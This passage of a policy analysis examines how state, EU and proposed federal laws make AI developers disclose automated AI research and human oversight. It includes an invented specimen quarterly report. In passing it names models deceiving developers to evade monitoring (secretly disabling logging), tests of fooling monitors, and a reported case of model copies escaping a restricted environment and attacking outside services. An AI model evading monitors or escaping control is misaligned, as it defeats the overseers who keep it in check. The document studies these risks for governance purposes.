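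Faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under this definition. A company might mention in its summary that its agents now write so much code that people can review only a tenth of it, since this could help a model evade control. Or it might write only that it had assessed the risk and found it low. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what information companies must give about internal deployments.

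Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This might cover a research agent that secretly disabled its own logging, but it would not require a company to report that an agent had doubled the company's output.

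### Models below the threshold

SB 53 could miss a highly capable model that took relatively little computing to train. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs") (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that too, so these models fall below the threshold. A commenter noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded it.

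SB 53 does not require a developer of frontier models to send the state summaries about its smaller models. An efficient company could therefore automate much of its research with a model the law doesn't cover. McCandlish expects this problem to grow, because AI that improves training methods could speed up progress without larger training runs. Since June, Anthropic has supported lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, even though it thinks this might affect its own models more than most competitors'. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition.

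### Which false statements California bans

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

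A company must meet both conditions to use the exception. Suppose an executive writes in an essay that engineers carefully review every change AI agents make to the company's training code, a safeguard that would help stop a model from evading control, but engineers actually approve 40% of the changes without reading them. The executive honestly relied on a two-year-old policy document and never checked whether anyone still followed it. The SEC would struggle to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but California could argue that the statement was unreasonable. This reasonableness test is close to the negligence standard the SEC used against Presto, but California would not need to connect the essay to a sale of securities.

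The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers few of the usual claims about automation. A false claim that AI writes 90% of a company's code is generally not about catastrophic risk. A false claim that the company's models can improve themselves without supervision is harder to classify, because it might exaggerate the risk of losing control, and the ban is not limited to statements that understate risk.

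Goals are also hard to challenge. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". No later event could prove that statement false. If Anthropic instead stated that people currently oversee all of its automated research, the attorney general could check the claim against the company's logs.

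Thresholds for accelerated research, such as Anthropic's, could become legally important if companies include them in the frameworks they publish under SB 53. A company that falsely denied meeting such a threshold could violate the law's ban on false statements and also face a penalty for not taking the safety measures it had promised. This gives companies a reason to leave such thresholds out of their frameworks or define them loosely.

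The LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That could happen in interviews and voluntary essays, where saying nothing is the safest choice. But companies can't avoid the subject in their frameworks and release reports, and the exception protects honest mistakes that had a reasonable basis. A $1 million penalty is also unlikely to frighten the largest companies, given that Anthropic, for example, took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17.0 billion.

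Employees may again be the best source of evidence. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. Unlike SEC whistleblowers, they aren't eligible for a share of the penalty. SB 53 may not cover an engineer who sees only a productivity dashboard, although California's general whistleblower law could still apply.

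### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. Lawmakers then replaced much of its text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

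The final act uses California's definition of covered models and applies to those "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to another law firm's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them. They must also submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues note. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's office.

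The most important difference may be the regulator. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has broad authority to write rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services collects the summaries but has no comparable power under SB 53 to prescribe what goes in them, and it must leave lawsuits to the attorney general.

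New York could therefore decide by regulation much of what California left to the companies. For example, the department might require companies to state in each summary what share of AI-written changes a person reviewed. A rule requiring them to report a progress multiple would be harder to justify, because the department would need to connect the speed of research to catastrophic risk. It could argue that a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to prepare safeguards.

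Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. Like the other two states' laws, it requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

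Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) wrote its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

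A company that signed the EU's code of practice must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before offering a model with systemic risk in the EU (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This report comes closer to covering automated research than anything in the American laws. It must describe how the company has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

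The company must also assess loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code's list of possible causes includes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. The code also includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when identifying risks.

These provisions still don't require any of the usual figures, such as the share of code written by AI. A company could accurately report that its researchers had used the model to write code and run experiments, without adding that the work went twice as fast. A good analysis of loss of control would probably include the speed, since it affects how much time people have to notice a problem, but the company writes that analysis itself.

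The AI Office receives the full reports, and the public gets summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce a risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the reports that California requires companies to publish when they release a model. Under the code, companies must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something important changes.

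On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules by demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

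| Question | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company report how far AI does its research? | Only if it bears on catastrophic risk | Only if it bears on catastrophic risk, unless new rules ask for more | Partly, by describing how it used the model to develop others |
| Who receives the report on internal deployment? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
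| How often? | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months | Before release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
| What can follow a false answer? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### One model under three laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $5 billion trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and gives it to its researchers in February 2027. By April, the company finds that its research is going twice as fast. It releases the model in October.

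In California, the company would already have to follow its framework for internal deployment. Its next quarterly summary, perhaps at the end of April, would cover any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using the model. The summary should explain any conclusion that faster research left people too little time to check the model's work, but it might not mention the speed at all if the company had concluded that its checks were keeping up. In October, the public would see a summary of the company's risk assessments, which might not mention faster research either.

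The company would have to send New York a similar summary, and by then the Department of Financial Services could have rules requiring more detail. If all of this had happened in the autumn of 2026, New York would have received nothing until the act took effect.

The AI Office would get the Model Report shortly before the October release, about six months after the company noticed the acceleration. The report would probably contain more about automation than the two American summaries, because the company would have to describe how it had used the model to develop other models. But by the time the office received the report, the company might have already used the model to help design its successor.

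If training the model had taken only 8 × 10^25 operations, California and New York would not require a summary about it, however much it sped up research. The EU would still require a report before release because training would have exceeded 10^25 operations.

The company might also keep the model internal and sell only its successor. The EU's main duties depend on a company placing a model on the market, and the Act largely exempts models that companies use only for research. The AI Office might therefore receive a thorough report on the successor without learning how much the unreleased model contributed to it. If the unreleased model exceeded 10^26 operations, the two states would still require quarterly summaries. The American laws therefore cover powerful internal models better than the EU's Act does, though the Act is better at covering efficient models that reach the public.

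In none of these versions must the company tell the public in April that its research has doubled in speed.

### Safety regulators and investors

Securities law might require the same company to say more if it were preparing to sell shares, because investors would want to know that its research had doubled in speed even if the change endangered no one. Emergency officials need to know about danger, whether or not it affects profits. SB 53 explicitly excludes lost share value from property damage, so a false claim about automation could wipe $100 billion off a company's value without causing any property damage under that act.

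A statement can therefore matter under one law and not the other. If a company greatly overstates how much code its engineers produce, investors may have a claim but California probably doesn't. If it falsely tells the public that it can shut down any research agent within a minute, California may have a case even if the company has no outside shareholders.

SB 53 doesn't define "material," so it is less clear how a California court would decide whether a false statement was material. The usual test in securities law is whether the statement would matter to a reasonable investor. That test would make little sense for a public safety law, so a court might instead ask whether the statement would matter to a regulator or an ordinary resident.

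Investors can't read the summaries companies send to California, and nobody outside the government can compare them with a company's S-1. If a company told California that automation had sharply reduced human oversight while assuring investors that people closely supervised its research, the contradiction could stay hidden for years. But SEC lawyers can demand the company's own copy of the summary, which would be strong evidence that its executives knew the truth.

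Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead regulators, partly because their published frameworks create a written record. But that record helps only if somebody can compare it with what happened. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if no outsider can check its reports.

### Enforcement so far

The laws are new, and much of what companies report under them is confidential. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The dispute was mainly about how to read the framework, which shows how much companies can gain from vague wording.

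SB 53 also failed to cover a serious incident, a hack involving OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. McCandlish has blamed the law's computing threshold for excluding an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A lower threshold might not be enough, because an intrusion that injures nobody often falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

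From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out details that could identify companies. The law does not require the office to report on the quarterly summaries, so the public may never learn whether any company has told the state that its research has sped up.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, but adds that California still has to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement. The quarterly summaries are a reasonable start, but they will produce little useful evidence if each company decides what to include.

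### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

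The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

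Ten days later, the Associated Press reported that Congress had stalled while states kept passing AI laws (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

An override could improve oversight if regular audits replaced the summaries companies write themselves, because auditors could look at the underlying records. But if the freeze covered SB 53, California would lose its quarterly summaries and, unless Congress replaced it, its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

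## Proposals to require reports on automation levels

No law now in force requires AI developers to tell anyone how much of their research is done by AI. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have developers report this, but they differ on whether the information should go to the government, investors or the public, and on whether the law should require it.

### What the proposals ask for

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the most detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It adapts the system under which listed American companies send the SEC regular reports and a short notice soon after any major event. Large AI developers would file quarterly reports on automation with a federal regulator, and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change.

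ARI singles out automated research because it could make every other danger develop faster than regulators can update their standards. People also oversee less of the research as automation grows, so reporting should be in place before that happens. Companies hold the evidence on whether self-improvement accelerates out of control or stalls, and they have reasons to keep it private.

The filings would be based on quantities that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of AI's output people had reviewed, and whether the reviewers had enough time and information to judge it. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the regulator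 would publish combined figures each year.

ARI's plan would cover a company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The company would report on its research as a whole, including work with smaller models. This would partly close the gap that California's SB 53 leaves for efficient models, but a company that had never crossed the threshold would still not have to report.

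Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. Reporting would start with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing power is used, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. They don't propose a timetable or penalties.

Charnock and colleagues ask for more description and fewer numbers. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a company, even if the public can use it too. A company would explain how long its models work without human steering, what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, whether it has tested its models' ability to fool its monitors, and which uses it forbids. The public would get summaries, while regulators and outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements would get the details. Companies would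 report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

METR has already tried a tiered arrangement of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers could therefore learn whether the redactions had affected the findings without seeing the redacted material. The drawback, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that evaluators like METR have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish. The post says that governing AI would be radically simpler if companies shared all their research.

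The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). IFP would like companies to publish much of what ARI wants them to file, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how often people review each type of task. But it recommends against legally requiring these figures. It would require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks, what incidents occur, and the written principles they train their models to follow. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers.

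This is a slightly odd place to draw the line, given that IFP argues that the public interest in each company's automation figures outweighs commercial secrecy, and acknowledges that companies now release such information "in a limited way or not at all". One of IFP's general criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, which may explain why it stopped there. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, welcomed the recommendations, and in *Import AI 468* (2026) he compared AI development to a car with an accelerator, no brake and no sophisticated instruments.

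IFP describes two bills that would require some reports. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, much as California requires. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to requiring reports on automation. A company would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted" had shown that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The condition "when unprompted" could exclude most of the cases that matter, because research agents normally work on tasks people give them. A model that doubled a laboratory's speed by following instructions might never trigger a report.

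The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests but can't make rules, has proposed a much broader and shallower form of disclosure. According to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025), the committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend that companies disclose AI's impact on their operations. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies say about AI. It wanted each listed company to define what it means by AI, explain how its board oversees AI, and report on material uses of AI inside the company and in consumer products. Under the committee's draft, quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), companies would include this information in existing sections of their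 filings. The same requirements would apply to all listed companies, from banks to AI laboratories, but not to unlisted laboratories.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP notes that the request is broad enough to cover many policies. It relates to reporting indirectly, because any agreement to slow down at a certain level of automation would need a way to measure automation.

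Dario Amodei has moved in the same direction. In a June 2026 essay, he explained that Anthropic had favored transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because stricter rules, written before anyone understood the risks, might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements". By June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company now wants qualified outsiders to test models in four areas, including automated research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Enforcing that wait would require records of when researchers started using the model and for what.

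| Proposal | Content | Recipient | Timing or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Computing used for autonomous work, and the extent of human review | Federal regulator, with public summaries on safety and oversight | Quarterly, and four business days after discovering a material change |
| Chan and colleagues | Four measures of automation and oversight to start with | Government, possibly with public industry totals | Not specified |
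| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of internal models | Public summaries, details for regulators and trusted outsiders | Test scores after major updates or every 90 days |
| IFP | Detailed automation figures | The public, voluntarily | Not specified |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models able to speed up AI research unprompted | Government | When a model shows the ability |
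| SEC's advisory committee | Definition of AI, board oversight and material uses | Investors | In existing company filings |

### A specimen quarterly report

The following report from an invented company, Example Labs, combines parts of these proposals. All its numbers are invented too.

| Item | Previous quarter | This quarter | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share, as a percentage of merged lines | 84% | 88% | Public |
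| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI's work | 24% | 31% | Public |
| Researchers' time spent coding or running experiments themselves | 33% | 22% | Public |
| Experimental computing used for experiments that AI chose and launched | 29% | 46% | Confidential |
| Number of changes to training code | 18,000 | 21,000 | Confidential |
| Share of those changes that no person reviewed | 15% | 30% | Public |
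| Serious defects in a random sample of 500 unreviewed changes | 10 | 10 | Public |
| Major decisions made without human approval | 0 of 11 | 0 of 14 | Confidential |
| Major decisions in which people adopted AI's advice unchanged | 4 of 11 | 9 of 14 | Confidential |
| Estimated progress multiple | 1.4 (range 1.1 to 2.1) | 1.6 (range 1.2 to 2.4) | Range public, central estimate and method confidential |

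Under the attached definitions, the company leaves out automatically generated files and counts code of unknown origin as human-written. "Major decisions" covers launching large training runs, giving staff a new model and changing the systems that monitor AI.

The code share is the figure most likely to be reported in headlines, but it is the least informative one in the report. It rose by four points, while the number of unreviewed changes to training code rose from 2,700 to 6,300. The sample suggests that about 2% of these changes contained a serious defect in both quarters, so the estimated number of defects rose from 54 to 126. The sample is small, and the true rate in either quarter could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. Still, a constant defect rate is not reassuring when the number of unreviewed changes has more than doubled.

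According to the time figures, researchers spent about 29% more time reviewing AI's work, assuming their number stayed the same, but they reviewed only 14,700 changes to training code, down from 15,300. The regulator would want to ask whether AI's changes are getting harder to check or people are spending the extra time on AI's analyses and experiment plans.

Example Labs estimated its progress multiple with Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, described earlier, holding computing constant. It thinks its staff work about 3.2 times as fast with AI, which gives a progress multiple of 1.6. The low end of the range assumes that they work only twice as fast and that staff speed matters relatively little to research. The high end assumes that they work five times as fast and that staff speed matters a lot. The ranges for the two quarters overlap so much that the rise from 1.4 to 1.6 is weak evidence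 of a real increase. But the top of the range is now well above two, so a company with a safety threshold at doubled progress could not rule out having met it. A law would have to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the range triggers any further duty.

The split between public and confidential lines partly follows Chan and colleagues, who rated the division of computing and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive and staff surveys as hardly sensitive. They rated data on defects as moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose poor oversight. ARI, by contrast, would make summaries of oversight public because it considers them less commercially sensitive and more useful to outsiders. The disagreement arises because "sensitive" can mean that a figure would help rivals or that it would embarrass the company, which is a poor reason to keep it secret.

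If Example Labs were publicly traded, it would still have duties to investors after filing a figure confidentially. Executives could face an insider-trading case if they bought shares knowing that AI was suddenly running nearly half of the company's experiments, provided that this news was material and not yet public.

The same jump shows the difficulty with reports between quarters. Suppose it happened because in February the company let agents launch small experiments without asking. Under ARI's plan, the four days would start when the company discovered a material change, and the company could claim that it discovered the change only when it added up the numbers in April. The decision itself might be a better trigger. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping a list of what AI may do without approval, and a significant addition to that list has a definite date.

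Relying on companies' own safety thresholds would be simpler, but nobody could compare the resulting reports. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, as Chan and colleagues quote it, is an impact equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Anthropic's threshold is based on a doubling of progress. One company could file years before the other even if both had automated the same amount of work.

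### Trade secrets and racing

Reports on automation could expose companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a breakdown of computing use could reveal a new training run long before release, and that a description of what agents do could show rivals a new way to use them. A government archive of such reports would also attract spies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an earlier proposal for sharing safety information, warned that malicious actors could intercept reports unless companies sent them securely.

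The best reply is that only some of the information needs to be secret. A rival would gain little from learning that nobody read 30% of Example Labs' code changes. IFP adds that most leading US and Chinese labs probably already know the main technical trends. The company can file sensitive information confidentially, publish it after a delay, or round the figures. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and require the regulator to match its security to the sensitivity of the filings.

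Publishing only industry-wide figures would protect companies' information less than it might seem, because so few companies would report. Suppose AI launches 20%, 30% and 70% of the experiments at three companies, and the government publishes the average of 40%. The company at 20% can work out that its two rivals average 50% and that it is far behind. It would be safer for the government to publish a broad range a year later.

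That company might then hurry to catch up. Charnock and colleagues concede that news of a big shift of computing towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automation, so they would keep such figures out of public reports. This is a good objection to publishing precise progress multiples, but a weaker argument for leaving things as they are. Companies already announce their most impressive numbers, and rivals who have to guess at the rest may assume the worst. A figure of 1.2 to 2.4 is less likely to cause panic than a claim that engineers produce 45 times as much code. Competition over oversight figures might be useful, because a company could want to show that it checks more of AI's work than its rivals.

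### Gaming and not measuring

Once a law sets a measure, companies will learn to produce favorable numbers. If the regulator counts changes that a person reviewed, a company can pay someone to click "approve" on 400 changes in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds each. A company that wanted to report a lower share of AI-written code could count a file as human-written whenever an engineer changed one line of it.

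ARI's proposal partly addresses this problem by having Congress write only broad categories into the law and letting the regulator change the detailed measurements as companies find ways around them. ARI would judge whether oversight is meaningful by whether the volume and speed of AI's work still let a supervisor properly assess each action, a test the 72-second reviewer would fail. Several measures together are also harder to game than one. If Example Labs approved everything without reading it, its share of unreviewed changes would fall, but so would the time its researchers spent reviewing, and checks of random samples would still reveal defects. However, when the regulator changes a definition, new figures can't be compared with earlier ones unless companies recalculate the earlier quarters.

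A reporting duty would also remove the incentive not to measure the progress multiple, as long as the law required companies to keep the underlying records. ARI would penalize knowingly false statements and failures to keep records, but protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. It would not penalize any developer "for a truthful disclosure alone".

That promise is limited, because under the same plan the regulator could respond to a filing by examining the company or demanding more reports, and a high figure could show that the company had crossed a threshold in its own safety framework. A law could reduce the temptation to understate automation by tying burdensome duties to what agents are allowed to do, which is easy to establish, rather than to a progress multiple that the company estimates itself. Some temptation would remain, because a company would rather not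 file any report that could lead to a pause.

### Cost and the advantage to incumbents

Reporting would be cheap for the largest developers. If Example Labs needed 20 people at $500,000 each a year, reporting would cost it $10 million a year, or about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the money would go to tracing defects back to AI's work and sampling work that nobody reviewed. These two tasks would also produce the most useful numbers.

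Duplicate reporting could annoy companies more than the basic cost of reporting. A developer might have to describe the same agents to California, New York, the European Union and a new federal regulator on four different forms. ARI would let a federal filing satisfy a state requirement if it covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Anthropic has likewise argued that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a law at least as strong, and only for the specific functions that law covers.

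The same $10 million would be a tenth of the training budget of a startup that had just reached ARI's $100 million threshold, so rules like this can protect the companies that lobby for them. Lawmakers could raise the threshold or let smaller developers file a short form, with perhaps three lines from the specimen. Either change would leave regulators with less information about small companies, and a small company that automates its research well may be the one that most needs watching. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Public reports could also help newcomers a little by showing how the leading companies divide work between people and AI.

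### Can the government compel these reports?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient with required disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. It held that a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

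The Court narrowed this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notices concerned the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed clinics disclose that they were unlicensed, partly because California had not shown that the harm it wanted to prevent was more than hypothetical.

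The code share in the specimen is a plain fact about the company's own work. A court would still have to decide whether *Zauderer* applies to a quarterly report, which isn't an advertisement. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington said in 2015 that *Zauderer* does not apply outside advertising. Congress and the SEC had required companies to say if their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning that minerals in them might have financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court struck down the required statement, which it had earlier compared to making a company "confess blood on its hands", but left in place the duties to investigate and to file reports without the label.

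A reporting law should therefore require counts rather than labels. ARI's test of "meaningful" human oversight could cause problems if companies had to declare that they had failed it. The regulator could instead collect the number of changes, the time spent on each and the defects found, and draw its own conclusion. The progress multiple is riskier than the counts because it depends on judgment. A law could reduce this risk by prescribing the method and letting the company explain why it disagrees with the result.

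The most difficult precedent for these proposals is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, where most of the leading developers are based. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, since it forced companies to reveal their views on contentious political subjects. The ruling covered even the required statistics, because companies had to report them by those contentious categories. California later agreed not to enforce these parts of the law.

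Charnock and colleagues' question about which "concerning model behaviours" a company monitors, and what it would do about them, looks uncomfortably similar. A state could reply that it is asking about the safety of the company's own systems, as regulators ask about a chemical plant, and not about the company's opinion of other people's speech. That difference is real, but companies and legislatures cannot be sure that a judge will accept it.

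Keeping reports confidential gives a reporting requirement only limited protection against a compelled-speech challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses report to the state on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated the reports as compelled speech even though the state would have kept them confidential. In 2011, the D.C. Circuit was more accepting of a rule that investment managers file their holdings with the SEC, partly because only the SEC would see the filings. Federal law has also long required financial reports, so a federal duty built on that model would probably be safer than a state law about AI's dangers.

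Any government that required these reports would need evidence that the problem is real. The evidence on the speed of progress conflicts. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The case for reports on oversight is stronger, because a court could hardly call that problem hypothetical. In July, copies of an unreleased OpenAI model worked together to break out of a restricted environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face.

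### Relying on fraud law and voluntary reports

SEC chairman Paul Atkins thinks no special rule is necessary. In response to the advisory committee, he said that investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. Existing rules already punish material lies and half-truths, and they avoid the constitutional risk and the danger of writing a bad measure into law. Companies have also made some fairly good disclosures under these rules, such as OpenAI's September post and Anthropic's June essay, which both contained data that no law specifically required.

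Companies can also stop sharing information voluntarily once it becomes valuable. IFP notes that OpenAI published detailed information in 2020 about how it trained GPT-3, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how models improve with scale. By 2024, many leading companies had stopped revealing how much computing they used for the main stage of training, according to Chan and colleagues. Google's decision to stop treating code share as relevant fits this pattern, though Google may have had a good reason for it.

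Without a new reporting duty, Example Labs could announce that AI wrote 88% of its code and leave out the doubling in unreviewed changes. Investors would probably have no claim unless the company had also said that engineers check AI's work, and California might never learn of the change either. Fraud law deals reasonably well with a false 88% figure but does little about the omitted 30% figure, which outsiders most need and the company has least reason to volunteer.

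A compromise would let companies stay silent but regulate any figures they chose to publish. A developer that advertised the share of its code written by AI would have to define that figure, keep reporting it for two years and also publish what share of the AI-written code people had reviewed. This would resemble the disclosure requirement upheld in *Zauderer*, since the extra facts would correct a possibly misleading claim. It would also stop companies from dropping a figure as soon as it became unflattering, though some would respond by publishing nothing.

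The compromise is therefore a poor substitute for confidential reports. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded from its workshop that automated AI research is a potential source of "major strategic surprise". A company that had secretly pulled far ahead would be the least likely to publicize how much of its code AI writes. Requiring companies to file a few counts each quarter would cover that company, while creating little work and keeping most of the sensitive details from rivals. The case for forcing it to publish a progress multiple is much weaker until researchers can estimate one more precisely than "somewhere between 1.2 and 2.4".

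## How outsiders could check the reports

A regulator that received Example Labs' quarterly report would still have to find out whether the numbers were true. It could check some of them within days using the company's internal records. Others depend on how the company would have performed if it had never used AI, and no records of that exist.

### What an auditor could test

A company's code repository stores every merged change with its date and author, and coding agents keep logs of what they produce. Suppose a company reports that AI wrote 90% of the lines it merged in September. An auditor could pick 400 of those lines at random and trace each one through the logs. If AI wrote 328 of them, or 82%, the true share is very probably between 78% and 86%, which is below the reported figure. The auditor should also compare the logs with records of model use, because an agent can't have written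 more code than its model generated.

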